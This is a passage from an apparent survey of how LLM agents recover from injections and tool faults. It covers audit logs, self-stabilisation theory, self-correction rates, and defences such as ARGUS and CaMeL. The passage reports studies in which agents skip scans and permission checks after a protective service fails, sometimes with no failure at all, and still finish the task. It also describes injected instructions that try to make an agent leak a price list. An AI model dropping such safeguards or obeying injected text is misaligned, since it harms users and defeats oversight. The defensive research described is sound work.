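| Goal-Autopilot | 80 | 10 | 0.95% |
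| Reflexion | 92 | 85 | 8.10% |
| StateFlow | 293 | 263 | 25.05% |

When Goal-Autopilot reported success, it was right 89% of the time, compared with 53% for StateFlow, but StateFlow completed more than three times as many tasks. The paper's table lists 85 correct reports for Goal-Autopilot, though the other figures add up only if the number is 80.

Within its ten-minute limit, Goal-Autopilot completed none of the 50 tasks that involved fixing real software. Across all tasks, it stopped without a result in 928 runs, and in 866 of these the audit had rejected the plan before the agent did any work. Much of its honesty therefore came from not attempting the task. Deng argues that a stopped run is easier to recover from than a wrong result that someone has already used. That is reasonable, but a user who leaves the agent running overnight may find that it never started the task.

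### Should the agent control its own tests and budget?

In *Goal-Autopilot*, a mistake in the model's plan can weaken the tests. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving control of the tests to the host, a part of the harness that the agent cannot change. The host loads a fixed graph of subtasks, each with a completion test that is hidden from the agent. If the subtask is to change an order, for example, the host could check the order record itself. If the test passes, the host issues a certificate that unlocks the next subtask. A message from the agent or a tool saying that the work is complete does not unlock it.

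The system mainly defends against attacks that waste an agent's tokens, for example by returning enormous results or repeated errors. Each subtask gets one token budget, which a retry cannot renew. If the agent uses up the budget or gets stuck in a loop, the host freezes the subtask and checks which operations took effect. It keeps the successful ones and allows an operation to be retried only if it can confirm the operation did not run. It then builds a new context from verified information.

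The host takes the tokens for recovery from a separate pool containing 10% of the run's total token allowance. All subtasks share this pool, which never refills and allows at most three recovery attempts per run. Without these limits, an attacker could keep causing failures to get the agent more tokens to waste.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on tasks such as changing airline bookings and handling retail orders. The table shows the results with Qwen3.8-Flash.

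| Attack | Tasks completed with recovery | Tasks completed without recovery | Subtasks completed after entering recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted text that stays in the context | 58% | 21% | 77% |
| Oversized tool results | 64% | 23% | 81% |
| Repeated false timeouts | 55% | 31% | 59% |

Recovery helped a great deal, but part of the gain came from repairing interruptions that the budgets caused. The system "without recovery" was the same system with its recovery feature switched off, so it still enforced the budgets and stopped when they ran out. An agent with the same graph but none of these controls often did about as well as the full system, and at the highest level of the first attack it completed 57% of tasks, compared with the full system's 43%.

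The system's main benefit was lower token use. With the largest tool results, it used 76.9% fewer tokens than the agent without controls. Without an attack, both completed 76% of tasks and used nearly the same number of tokens.

Because the model does not write the tests, people have to define them in advance, which limits the system to supported tasks. The host can also certify an effect only if it shows up in a record the host trusts, such as an order in the company's database.

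### How can recovery drop a protection?

An agent can skip a safeguard and still pass a completion test. Suppose it has to scan a report for sensitive information, check that it has permission, and then upload the report. If the scanner fails and the agent uploads the report anyway, a test that checks only whether the report arrived will pass.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, measured how often this happens. They gave seven models 12 kinds of task involving files, uploads and databases. In some runs, they made the protective service fail temporarily, as an attacker could by using up a shared quota. No one told the agent to skip the protection.

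When a fault targeted the protective service, agents dropped a protection afterward in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 runs with a random fault. In 39 of these 50 cases, the agent still finished the task, so the user might not notice anything wrong. Agents encountered the targeted faults more often, which explains part of the difference.

Agents also skipped protections in 84 of 251 runs where nothing had failed. When faults targeted the protective service, GPT-4.1 mini left out protections from the start in 25 of 36 runs, while DeepSeek Flash kept them in all 36. Five of the seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may not apply to the latest models.

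In 68 of the 1,296 runs in a second experiment, agents received authentic evidence that a protection had failed but continued with an unprotected action anyway.

Ma and colleagues designed a system called ARGUS to keep these requirements in force when an agent changes its plan. The operator attaches each requirement to an action, whichever tool the agent uses to carry it out. Before an upload, for example, the harness needs evidence that someone scanned this version of the file and authorised this destination. If the file changes, the old scan no longer counts. The requirements still outstanding at step *t* are

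*U*ₜ = {*o* ∈ *O*(*P*, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ) : the evidence *E*ₜ does not satisfy *o* in state *s*ₜ},

where *O* gives the requirements that the operator's rules *P* place on action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ. ARGUS blocks the action unless *U*ₜ is empty.

The agent can still choose another route, such as using a different scanner that provides equivalent evidence if the first is unavailable. The order of steps matters too, because only a copy made before a file is edited preserves the original. ARGUS can test a proposed plan on copies of the files, and it checks the requirements again immediately before each real action.

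Ma and colleagues tested this in 864 further runs with four models. All 97 losses of protection occurred without ARGUS, and none occurred in the 576 runs with it. The researchers note that a gate that checks every relevant action should produce this result if it works correctly. The effect on agents' ability to finish their tasks is less obvious. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks if ARGUS only blocked unsafe actions, but 21 of 33 if it also explained how to meet the missing requirement. With these explanations, DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35, while the other two models gained little. Agents executed only 21 plans that ARGUS had approved in advance, so the explanations probably helped more than the plan checks.

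Recorded permission can also go out of date. In 112 scripted cases, the agent's permission had expired, changed or become impossible to confirm by the time it tried to act. A version of ARGUS that relied on the earlier permission blocked none of these actions, while a version that checked again blocked all of them.

Operators have to write the requirements for ARGUS and connect each type of action to it, and any tool they leave out can bypass its checks. The recovery guidance also helped some models much more than others, so an agent may not find a safe route even when one exists.

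### Can the records survive a rollback?

These records are useful only if they survive the agent's own changes to its state. An approval stored only in the conversation may disappear when the harness summarises or restores that conversation. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes keeping an audit log outside the agent's control and adding an entry whenever the harness moves state.

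| When the harness… | It records… |
|---|---|
| reads a tool result | the source, how far to trust it and a fingerprint of the content |
| builds the context | the rules, tool descriptions and memories it loaded |
| summarises the context | the names, identifiers and user restrictions it kept or lost |
| saves a memory | the source of the entry and its authority |
| combines memories | the entries it used, replaced or withdrew |
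| carries out an action | the tool, details, approval and number of times the approval has been used |
| rolls back | the versions of the files, conversation and memory it restored, and the matching server cache |
| passes work to another agent | the task, information and permissions it passed on |

A rollback can cause duplicate payments. Keeping the count of approvals outside the restored state helps prevent them, because the harness can detect that the agent has already used an approval and stop a second payment.

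The server that runs the model can also retain information after a rollback, because it may cache calculations from earlier text to avoid repeating them. Shah and Kathrotia cite *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, in which Zhang and Yang (2026) found that leftover cache data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the discarded text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in services that keep a session open across the rollback.

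The full log was tested on 240 controlled runs, half of which contained a planted fault, such as a lost user restriction, a reused approval or an incomplete rollback. It exposed 98.3% of the faults with no false alarms. A log of tool calls alone exposed 16.7%, and a standard trace of the agent's activity exposed 23.3% but also flagged 35% of the normal runs. The step that caused the problem could be identified from the full log in 98.3% of the faulty runs, but in 48.3% when the log lacked links showing where content came from.

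These results probably overstate how well the log would work elsewhere, because the researchers designed the faults around the same transfers the log covers. They have not yet tested the log on live agents in ordinary use.

Each log entry averages 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers would need about half a megabyte. Most entries take less than 25 microseconds to create. Full transcripts need extra storage, and a thousand screenshots could take gigabytes. Some checks also need another call to a language model, for example to decide whether a reworded summary still contains a user's restriction. Without such checks, the log exposed 91.7% of the faults.

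The log cannot include actions the agent takes through channels the harness does not monitor. Commercial model providers may also hide their server caches, in which case the harness can only record that the cache is unknown and resend the prompt in a way that avoids it.

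## What would a formal guarantee of recovery promise?

A formal guarantee of recovery would promise that an agent returns to its task from any state a disturbance could leave it in, and then stays on the task until a new disturbance occurs. Computer scientists have proved such guarantees for networks of simple machines since the 1970s, but no one seems to have published a proof for a language-model agent. The closest results cover narrower questions, such as when rechecking an answer does more good than harm. Some agent systems have proofs, but these mostly show that the agent will never take certain harmful actions, which is also true of an agent that does nothing.

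### Self-stabilisation

Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control*, studied groups of machines that have to coordinate even though each machine can see only its own state and its neighbours'. In every such design he knew of, an error could leave the group in a bad state forever. He asked whether machines following simple local rules could always get back to a good state by themselves, and found three sets of rules that achieve this.

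The designer chooses a set *L* of legitimate states for the whole system. Suppose the system passes through the states *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. Convergence means that, whatever *s*₀ is, the system reaches some state in *L* after a finite number of steps. Closure means that if *s*ₜ is in *L*, then so is *s*ₜ₊₁. A system with both properties is self-stabilising, because it eventually enters *L* and never leaves. Both properties must hold no matter which machine moves next, and at least one machine must always be able to move.

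Faults do not appear in this definition because a fault only gives the system a new starting state. *Loosely-self-stabilizing Byzantine-tolerant Binary Consensus for Signature-free Message-passing Systems* (Georgiou, Marcoullis and colleagues, 2021) describes a transient fault as any temporary violation of a system's design assumptions that leaves its program intact. Such a fault might corrupt a message, a sequence number or the record of which instruction comes next. The system has to recover only after the last fault.

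For the assistant booking a meeting, the legitimate states might be those from which its normal behaviour leads to a correct booking. Convergence would mean that it returns to such a state after any injection, false memory or tool error. Closure would mean that it does not then leave the legitimate states through its own mistakes.

### How three machines recover

Dijkstra's simplest example is a ring of machines that must take turns, perhaps because they share a printer. Each machine holds a number and can see the number of the machine to its left. With three machines and the numbers 0, 1 and 2, the rules are:

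- Machine 0 may move if its number equals machine 2's. It then adds one to its number, or goes back to 0 if the number was 2.
- Machines 1 and 2 may each move if their number differs from that of the machine to their left. They then copy that machine's number.

If a machine may move, we can think of it as holding a token that lets it use the printer. A state is legitimate if exactly one machine holds a token. Suppose a fault leaves the ring in the state (0, 2, 1), and machine 1 happens to move first.

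| State | Machines that may move | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | Machine 1 copies the 0 from machine 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | Machine 2 copies the 0 from machine 1 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | Machine 0 adds one |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | Machine 1 copies the 1 from machine 0 |

The ring has recovered after one move, and from then on the token passes from machine to machine. It would have recovered just as quickly if machine 2 had moved first, because the state would then have been (0, 2, 2), in which only machine 1 may move.

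This ring is small enough to check completely. It has 27 possible states, of which 15 have one token, six have two and six have three. From any of the 12 bad states, the ring reaches a legitimate state in at most two moves, and no move from a legitimate state leads to a bad one.

### Why larger rings also recover

Dijkstra states without proof that the same rules work for a ring of any size, as long as there are at least as many numbers as machines and only one machine moves at a time. Aspnes proves a version with *n* machines and *n* + 1 numbers in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020).

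The ring always has at least one token. If no copying machine can move, each has the same number as its left neighbour, so all the numbers in the ring are equal and machine 0 can move.

There are more numbers than machines, so at least one number, *c*, is missing from the ring at the start. Only machine 0 can introduce a new number, and it works through them in order, so it eventually reaches *c*. It cannot move again until the last machine also holds *c*. The last machine can get *c* only by copying it, so *c* must first pass through every machine in between. At that point, all the machines hold *c* and there is exactly one token.

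We also need to know that machine 0 will keep moving until it reaches *c*. Aspnes shows this with a quantity that falls with every move. Let *g* be the number of times machine 0 still has to add one before it reaches *c*. Number the machines from 0 to *n* − 1, and let *u*ᵢ be 1 if machine *i* + 1 disagrees with machine *i*, and 0 if they agree. The quantity is

Φ = *n* × *g* + the sum of (*n* − 1 − *i*) × *u*ᵢ for *i* from 0 to *n* − 2.

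When a machine copies its neighbour, it removes a disagreement on its left and may create one on its right, where disagreements count for less, so Φ falls by at least 1. When machine 0 adds one, the first term falls by *n* and the sum rises by at most *n* − 1, so Φ again falls by at least 1. Since Φ starts at no more than about 1.5*n*² and can't go below zero, the ring recovers within that many moves.

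The argument starts from a number missing from the ring, but with three machines and only three numbers, the state (0, 2, 1) has none missing. Machine 0 cannot move in that state, so the first move must be a copy. The copy removes one of the three numbers from the ring, and the rest of the argument then applies.

### What self-stabilisation does not promise

The ring may do harm before it recovers. In the state (0, 2, 1), two machines hold tokens, so both may use the printer at once and spoil each other's pages. The guarantee covers the state of the ring, not the pages printed in the meantime. An agent with the same guarantee could forward a confidential price list before it returns to booking the meeting.

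A self-stabilising system also cannot confirm that it has recovered. As Aspnes explains, a machine could store a note that everything is fine, but a fault could write the same note while the system is broken, so the system has to keep checking forever. Georgiou and colleagues add that a task can still finish, although the machines have to keep exchanging messages afterwards. For an agent, this means that a note in its own memory that it has dealt with an injection is poor evidence that it has.

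Finally, the guarantee depends on how the designer defines the legitimate states. If every state counts as legitimate, any system is self-stabilising, a case Dijkstra dismisses as trivial. *Introducing the Self-Stabilizing SLEEPING Model* (2026) replaces closure with correctness, which requires every run that starts from a legitimate state to satisfy a separate specification of the task. Under this definition, the assistant would have to book the meeting, not just stay in states that look acceptable.

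### Weaker versions

Full self-stabilisation is often too strict a requirement, so researchers have defined weaker versions. *Probabilistic Self-Stabilization* (Becchetti, Clementi and colleagues, 2015) lists the first four below, and Georgiou and colleagues use the last.

| Version | How it differs from Dijkstra's definition |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic | The machines may make random choices on the way to a legitimate state |
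| Weak | At least one possible run from each starting state must reach a legitimate state, but other runs may not |
| Pseudo | The system may leave the legitimate states for a finite time |
| *k*-stabilisation | The system has to recover only from states that differ from a legitimate one in at most *k* machines |
| Loose | After it recovers, the system may break its specification, but only rarely and briefly |

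The difference between the weak and probabilistic versions matters for agents. Suppose an assistant has gone off task and could recover by opening the calendar. Weak self-stabilisation requires only that opening the calendar is possible, so it can hold even if the assistant never opens it. If the assistant had a 50% chance of opening the calendar at each step, independent of its earlier steps, the chance that it was still off task after ten steps would be 1 in 1,024.

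Becchetti and colleagues propose a further version, which promises only that the system will very probably reach a legitimate state from any start and then very probably stay in the legitimate states for a long time. Their example has *n* balls in *n* bins. In each round, every non-empty bin sends one ball to a bin chosen at random. If a legitimate state is one in which no bin holds more than about log *n* balls, the system reaches one within a number of rounds proportional to *n*, even if all the balls start in one bin. It can still leave the legitimate states by chance. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so this version fits them better than Dijkstra's does.

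Georgiou and colleagues wanted a group of computers to agree on a single value even when some of them behave maliciously and any of them may suffer a transient fault. No one knew how to meet Dijkstra's definition under those conditions. Their algorithm offers a looser guarantee, under which it may break its rules with a probability on the order of 2⁻ᴹ, where the designer chooses *M*. Adding one to *M* halves this bound and requires roughly 3*n* more bits of memory on each of the *n* computers.

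### The closest work on language-model agents

*MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adapts closure to a network of language-model agents that pass tasks to one another. It addresses gray failures, in which an agent still replies in the expected format but its work has become persistently worse, perhaps because of stale memory or a broken tool. The system has to stop such an agent from spoiling tasks, then let it return once it works properly again.

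Neighbouring agents review every piece of work before anyone uses it. One reviewer scores it three times and takes the middle score. If that score is low or the three scores vary widely, two reviewers discuss the work and replace it if they still find it poor. The network also compares each agent's recent scores with those of its neighbours on the same kind of task. An agent that keeps falling well short is isolated, meaning it gets no ordinary work. After every ten tasks, an isolated agent becomes eligible for a test task, and good results let it return in stages.

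Suppose agent *i* becomes degraded at task *b*, the network first isolates it at task *c*, and the agent recovers at task *r*. Chen and colleagues define the detection delay as *c* − *b*. Closure holds if

*i* is isolated at every task *t* with *c* ≤ *t* < *r*.

If the agent returns to normal work for good at task *u*, the reintegration delay is *u* − *r*.

They tested this on 630 mathematics problems with six agents, two of which degraded and later recovered at different times. To degrade an agent, they replaced its model, gpt-oss-120b, with a tiny one. The table shows averages over five runs.

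| Degraded agent | Detection delay | Closure held | Reintegration delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 8.0 tasks | 5 of 5 runs | 46.0 tasks |
| A3 | 12.4 tasks | 5 of 5 runs | 45.0 tasks |

From the first degradation onward, the network solved 81.2% of the problems. The best of five other systems solved 80.6% but used more than twice as many tokens. The network also isolated every degraded agent in separate tests with up to 576 agents, a third of which were degraded.

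These results are encouraging, but they are measurements of a few runs and do not prove a guarantee. Chen and colleagues also use "closure" to mean that a faulty agent stays isolated until it recovers, while Dijkstra's definition requires that a healthy system stay healthy. They do not define convergence from an arbitrary state, and their experiments did not corrupt the review scores or the record of which agents were isolated. The researchers also gave the agents their original model back, so the agents did not recover by themselves.

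The only convergence result they use concerns routing, where each agent estimates its distance to the nearest agent with a given skill. A standard algorithm makes these estimates settle in finite time if the network stays the same and messages arrive reliably. Routing is ordinary software, and the proof doesn't involve the language models.

### When does another round of self-correction help?

A simpler kind of theory asks whether an agent that checks its own answer is likely to improve it. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, model an answer as either correct or incorrect. Let Acc be the share of answers that are correct before a pass of self-correction. The error correction rate (ECR) is the share of incorrect answers that the pass makes correct, and the error introduction rate (EIR) is the share of correct answers that it makes incorrect. Afterwards, the share of correct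 answers is

Acc × (1 − EIR) + (1 − Acc) × ECR.

Subtracting Acc gives the change in accuracy:

(1 − Acc) × ECR − Acc × EIR.

The pass therefore helps only if

ECR / EIR > Acc / (1 − Acc).

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, so its Acc is 0.9, and its EIR is 0.02. Another pass will spoil 18 of the 900 correct answers. To raise its accuracy, the model has to fix more than 18 of the 100 wrong ones, so its ECR must be above 0.18. This is harder for a model that starts out more accurate, because it has more correct answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same effect and notes that it particularly affects reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

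Liu and Meng tested seven models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of general questions. When the models corrected their own answers, o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points in accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level. The other four, including GPT-5, became less accurate. The three models that avoided a loss all had an EIR below 0.5%. When Liu and Meng told GPT-4o mini to verify its answer before changing it, its EIR fell from 2% to zero, and self-correction raised its accuracy by 0.2 points instead of lowering it by 6.2.

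Reitich (2026) derives the same condition in *Correction and Corruption* and applies it to any extra step that may change an answer. In one experiment, two small models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, each solved the same 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after seeing the other's working.

| Model that answered again | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
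|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, after seeing Mistral's working | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 83.8% | 67.4% |
| Mistral, after seeing Llama 3.2's working | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 34.6% | 85.2% |

Llama would have had to fix 114 wrong answers to break even at that rate of spoiled answers, but it had only 81.

Accuracy before and after a pass is not enough to calculate the two rates. Reitich cites a study by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 problems correctly before self-correction and 183 after. It might have fixed none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or fixed all nine and spoiled 17. Its recovery rate could therefore have been anything from 0% to 100%.

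The two rates also change with the information a model receives. Reitich asked a model to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them when it worked alone and 100 when it also received material from another model. A developer therefore can't measure the rates once and assume they will hold for a different task or prompt.

This model also shows what convergence and closure would require of self-correction. If every pass has the same rates, an incorrect answer eventually becomes correct as long as ECR is above zero, but it then stays correct only if EIR is exactly zero. With an EIR of 2%, a correct answer has about a 49% chance of surviving 35 passes. Over many passes, accuracy settles at

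ECR / (ECR + EIR),

which is 90% when ECR is 0.18 and EIR is 0.02. More passes will not get it any higher.

None of these experiments involved an agent trying to return to a task after an injection or a tool failure. In a question-answering test, the model can replace a wrong answer without consequences, but an agent that has already sent an email may be unable to correct its mistake even if it notices it.

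### Bounded drift and recovery time

Another approach ignores whether the agent is right and asks whether its expectations stay close to what it observes. Or (2026), in *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems*, takes this idea from the Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. At each step *t*, the agent predicts what evidence it will see. Let *ν*ₜ be the difference between the actual evidence and the prediction, and let *S* be the normal variance of that difference. Or defines

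*e*ₜ = *ν*ₜ² / *S*,

and calls the average of the last *H* values of *e* the drift score, *D*ₜ. The agent is stable if there are limits *B* and *B*′ and a probability *δ* between 0 and 1 such that, at every step,

Pr(*e*ₜ ≤ *B*) ≥ 1 − *δ* and Pr(*D*ₜ ≤ *B*′) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

The definition means little unless an operator fixes these limits in advance. In Or's experiment, *ν*ₜ measures the angle between two vectors and cannot exceed 2, so every agent would count as stable if the limits were high enough.

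Recovery time starts when the drift score rises above an alarm level *τ* and ends when it falls to *κτ* or below, where *κ* is less than 1. With *κ* set to 0.85 and an alarm level of 2.0, an agent whose score passed 2.0 at step 12 and fell to 1.7 at step 16 would have taken four steps to recover. Mean time to recovery is the average over only the cases in which the agent recovered.

That omission made a large difference in the experiment. A simple test agent spent 30 steps gathering passages to answer a question. From step 5, its search tool returned real passages that belonged to a different question. The system detected drift in 79.2% of 120 runs, on average about eight steps after the fault began. The mean recovery time was four steps, but the agent recovered in only 3% of the runs with detected drift, or about three runs. The paper also does not name a language model behind the agent,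 so we can infer little about current models from these percentages.

Or notes that stability "does not imply semantic correctness", and the experiment illustrates why. An agent with no recovery system gradually adapted to the wrong passages. Its drift score fell because its predictions began to match its inputs, which made it appear stable even as its internal state moved further from the original question. The agent with the recovery system strayed less from the question, even in runs where its drift score never returned to normal.

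The agent never recovered when Or removed its ability to switch to another source of evidence. The search tool stayed broken, so restoring an earlier state would only lead the agent back to the same wrong passages.

A persistent fault can also hold a stable system away from the right answer. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) models agents that correct one another's beliefs after a delay. If a fault keeps pushing their beliefs in one direction, the group generally settles away from the truth. Suppose, for example, that a fault adds one unit of error each round and a correction then removes half of the total. The error settles at one unit. The paper's results are exact for its linear equations, but nobody has shown how closely real agents follow those equations.

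Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, consider agents that control physical systems such as vehicles. They derive limits on how fast an agent may adjust its controller, how often it may switch strategies and how long its decisions may take. These limits have to be considered together, because changes that are safe on their own can destabilise the system in combination. The most autonomous agents in their framework can also revise their own goals, so a vehicle could remain stable while heading to a destination its passenger didn't choose.

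Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, compare an agent's way of recovering from failed tool calls with the best possible one. They call the gap expected recovery regret and relate it to an efficiency score that developers can measure. An agent with a small gap recovers nearly as well as possible under the circumstances, but it may still often fail to recover.

One published theorem shows when full recovery is impossible. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) treats an agent's state as a list of ingredients, each of which is active or inactive. Let *D* be the set of ingredients that drift has changed and *P* the set that a prompt can change. If the only corrections are prompts, then the partial recovery score introduced earlier, on which 1 means a full return, satisfies

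score ≤ |*P* ∩ *D*| / |*D*|,

leaving out the same small constant as before. The proof is short: no prompt can change an ingredient outside *P*, so any damage there remains. If an injection has changed two things that a prompt can fix and three that it can't, such as stored settings, the score can never exceed 0.4. The agent may still describe its mistake perfectly and promise not to repeat it.

### Preventing harm and returning to the task

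Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. In the agreement problem that Georgiou and colleagues study, one safety requirement is that no two working computers choose different values, and the liveness requirement is that every working computer eventually chooses a value.

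For the booking assistant, a safety guarantee might be that it never sends the price list outside the company, and a liveness guarantee might be that it eventually books the meeting. An assistant could meet only the safety guarantee by refusing every request, or only the liveness guarantee by sending the list outside the company and then booking the meeting.

A finite test can refute the safety guarantee but not the liveness guarantee. If the assistant sends the list at step 4, the safety guarantee has failed. If it hasn't booked the meeting by step 100, it might still do so at step 101. A useful promise of recovery therefore needs a deadline.

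*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, which provides a safety guarantee by fixing an agent's plan from the user's request alone. One model sees only that request and writes the plan as a short program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and web pages and extracts the details the program needs. A stranger's text can supply a detail such as a date, but it cannot add a step to the program. If the user asked only for a booking, the injected instruction to forward the price list has no effect, because the program contains no step that sends it.

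Sometimes the program needs to send data, so CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks this information against a policy, which might allow the agent to email a document only to people who already have access to it. That policy would keep the price list from a stranger even if the injection changed the recipient's address.

The guarantee is limited to what the policy covers. If the policy has no rule about meeting times, a malicious email can still supply a false time, and the program will book the meeting for that time. CaMeL also doesn't prevent an injection from distorting a summary that the agent merely shows to the user.

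On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That seven-point drop is modest for a proof of security, and many of the guards discussed earlier reduce task completion far more. But the proof does not guarantee that the agent will finish a task.

Other guarantees for agents have the same form. Goal-Autopilot never falsely reports success if its assumptions hold, but it stopped without a result in most of its runs. DART's proof shows which rollbacks a harness must not allow on their own, but does not show that a safe rollback always exists. ARGUS, the system from Ma and colleagues, blocks any action that lacks a required protection but does not ensure that the agent finishes the task.

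Sometimes an agent cannot have both kinds of guarantee. Li's proof about timeouts implies that an agent that always pays an invoice by a fixed deadline will sometimes pay twice, unless the payment service limits delays or recognises repeated requests. If the agent never risks a second payment, it must sometimes leave the invoice unpaid.

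## Which assumptions behind the guarantees do open-ended agents break?

Open-ended agents at least partly break every main assumption behind a proof of recovery. Such a proof assumes a set of states that people can reason about, a definition of correct behaviour, and faults that eventually stop and leave the program intact. Most agents also cannot recover from an error until something detects it. Researchers have found partial substitutes, but these mostly limit the harm an agent can do rather than ensure that it returns to its task.

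### Can anyone check every state?

Dijkstra's three-machine ring has 27 states, so a person can check them all. If a language model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the number of possible contexts of 1,000 tokens is

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

The number of cases is finite, but no computer could check them all one by one. A thousand tokens is also only a page or two of text, and agents often work with far more.

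Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) prove in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that a model with a vocabulary of *T* tokens and room for *K* tokens of context is equivalent to a Markov chain with roughly *T*ᴷ states. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one. For GPT-3, a model from 2020, they count about 10⁹⁶³² possible moves between states. Its developers trained it on about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, so its training data contained almost none of these moves.

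Most of these contexts are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates that the number of meaningful ones is closer to *T* × *b*ᴷ⁻¹, where *b* is the number of tokens that can sensibly follow the text so far. Even if *b* were only 10, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁴ meaningful contexts of 1,000 tokens. The outside world adds more states, because the same context can occur with different calendars, inboxes and bank balances.

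Recovery can be provable even in a large system. Aspnes's argument covers rings of any size because it relies on a quantity that falls with every move until the ring has recovered. No one seems to have found such a quantity for a language model returning to its task.

Zekri and colleagues prove that if a model keeps adding to its own text and dropping the oldest tokens, the probabilities of its possible contexts approach fixed values that do not depend on the original prompt. This convergence is useful only if it leads to the right states, and here the model would eventually lose all trace of the user's request along with the injected instruction. A real harness would normally keep putting the request back into the context.

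### What can a simplified set of states hide?

The usual way to deal with too many states is abstraction, which means treating many different contexts as one state. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds simplified models from recordings of agents that wrote code, browsed the web and served customers. It reduces each message to a label, such as the name of the tool the agent called, and treats all moments with the same latest label as one state. The model allows a move between two states if that move occurred in the recordings, except for some moves that occurred only once.

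Models built from twelve sets of recordings had only 7 to 43 states, yet could replay on average at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs. But failed runs also followed the moves the models permitted, so whether a run fitted the model predicted failure no better than chance.

Cho and colleagues got better predictions by adding details about each state, such as how often the agent visited it, how long the messages were and how many errors occurred. Given one failed run and one successful run, the resulting classifier rated the failed one as riskier 70% to 94% of the time, depending on the dataset. On one set of programming tasks, the figure was 80%, compared with 72% for simpler statistics about the whole run. The simplified states therefore help organise the evidence, but much of that evidence is information the states themselves leave out.

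It was harder to warn of failure while a run was still in progress. On the programming tasks, a simple monitor raised its alarm about a third of the way through, on average. Of the runs it flagged, 85.9% failed, compared with 84.3% of all runs. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.904, slightly worse than the 0.914 from flagging every run.

Merging states can hide the difference between a harmless action and a harmful one. An assistant that has just emailed a meeting time to a supplier and one that has just emailed a price list to a stranger would both be in the state "sent email". The model also checks only whether each action may follow the one before it, so a harmful run passes if every pair of consecutive actions is familiar. In the customer-service recordings, successful and failed runs produced identical models and differed only in how often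 each move occurred.

*Stateful CARS* (2026) gives a condition for merging safely. Let *L*(*h*) be the set of valid ways to continue after a history *h*, and let *φ*(*h*) be its simplified state. Merging is safe if

*φ*(*h*) = *φ*(*h*′) implies *L*(*h*) = *L*(*h*′).

The two assistants fail this condition because one leaked the price list and should now tell the user, while the other has nothing to report. To satisfy it, a state may have to include permissions, database facts, the identifiers in use and the remaining budget. The paper also assumes a fixed list of actions and an environment that always responds in the same way. These assumptions suit a booking system better than the open web.

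The effect of an imperfect abstraction can be quantified. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) reduces the record of a run to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the agent can write files and whether it has already done something irreversible. A filter then permits only certain actions in each state, and always permits the agent to stop and hand over to a person. Baheri and Wei use logs of earlier runs to calculate an upper limit on the chance of reaching an unsafe state within *T* steps. The limit applies to any model behind the filter, so an operator can change models without recalculating it.

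The calculation assumes that once we know the simplified state and the next action, the rest of the record tells us nothing more about what will happen. Suppose this is not quite true, and let *η* be the largest total difference between the outcome probabilities for two histories in the same state. The limit then rises by at most

*T* × *η* / 2.

If hidden details can move half a percentage point of probability from a safe outcome to an unsafe one, *η* is 0.01. Over 50 steps, this could add 25 percentage points to the limit, so a small flaw in the abstraction matters much more in a long task.

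In a simulated file system, seven agents produced no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 runs with the filter in place. But Baheri and Wei point out that a filter that stops every agent immediately would also satisfy the guarantee. They therefore search for a less restrictive filter, but their theorem does not guarantee that the agent will return to its task.

### Who can define correct behaviour?

El Hamraoui and colleagues define a task *T* by the set of all acceptable ways to carry it out,

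*G*(*T*) = {*X*⁽¹⁾, *X*⁽²⁾, …},

where each *X* is a sequence of reads and writes. A run succeeds if it is equivalent to at least one of these sequences. Runs can be equivalent even if they read things in a different order or use different tools to reach the same final state. Drift starts at step *d* if the earlier steps match an acceptable sequence but no acceptable sequence matches the run from *d* onwards. (As written, this also holds for every step before *d*, so we should take the latest step that qualifies.)

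For a simple booking, a rule can describe the whole set without listing every member. The rule is that the calendar must contain one new meeting with the supplier at a time that suits both sides, and nothing else may change.

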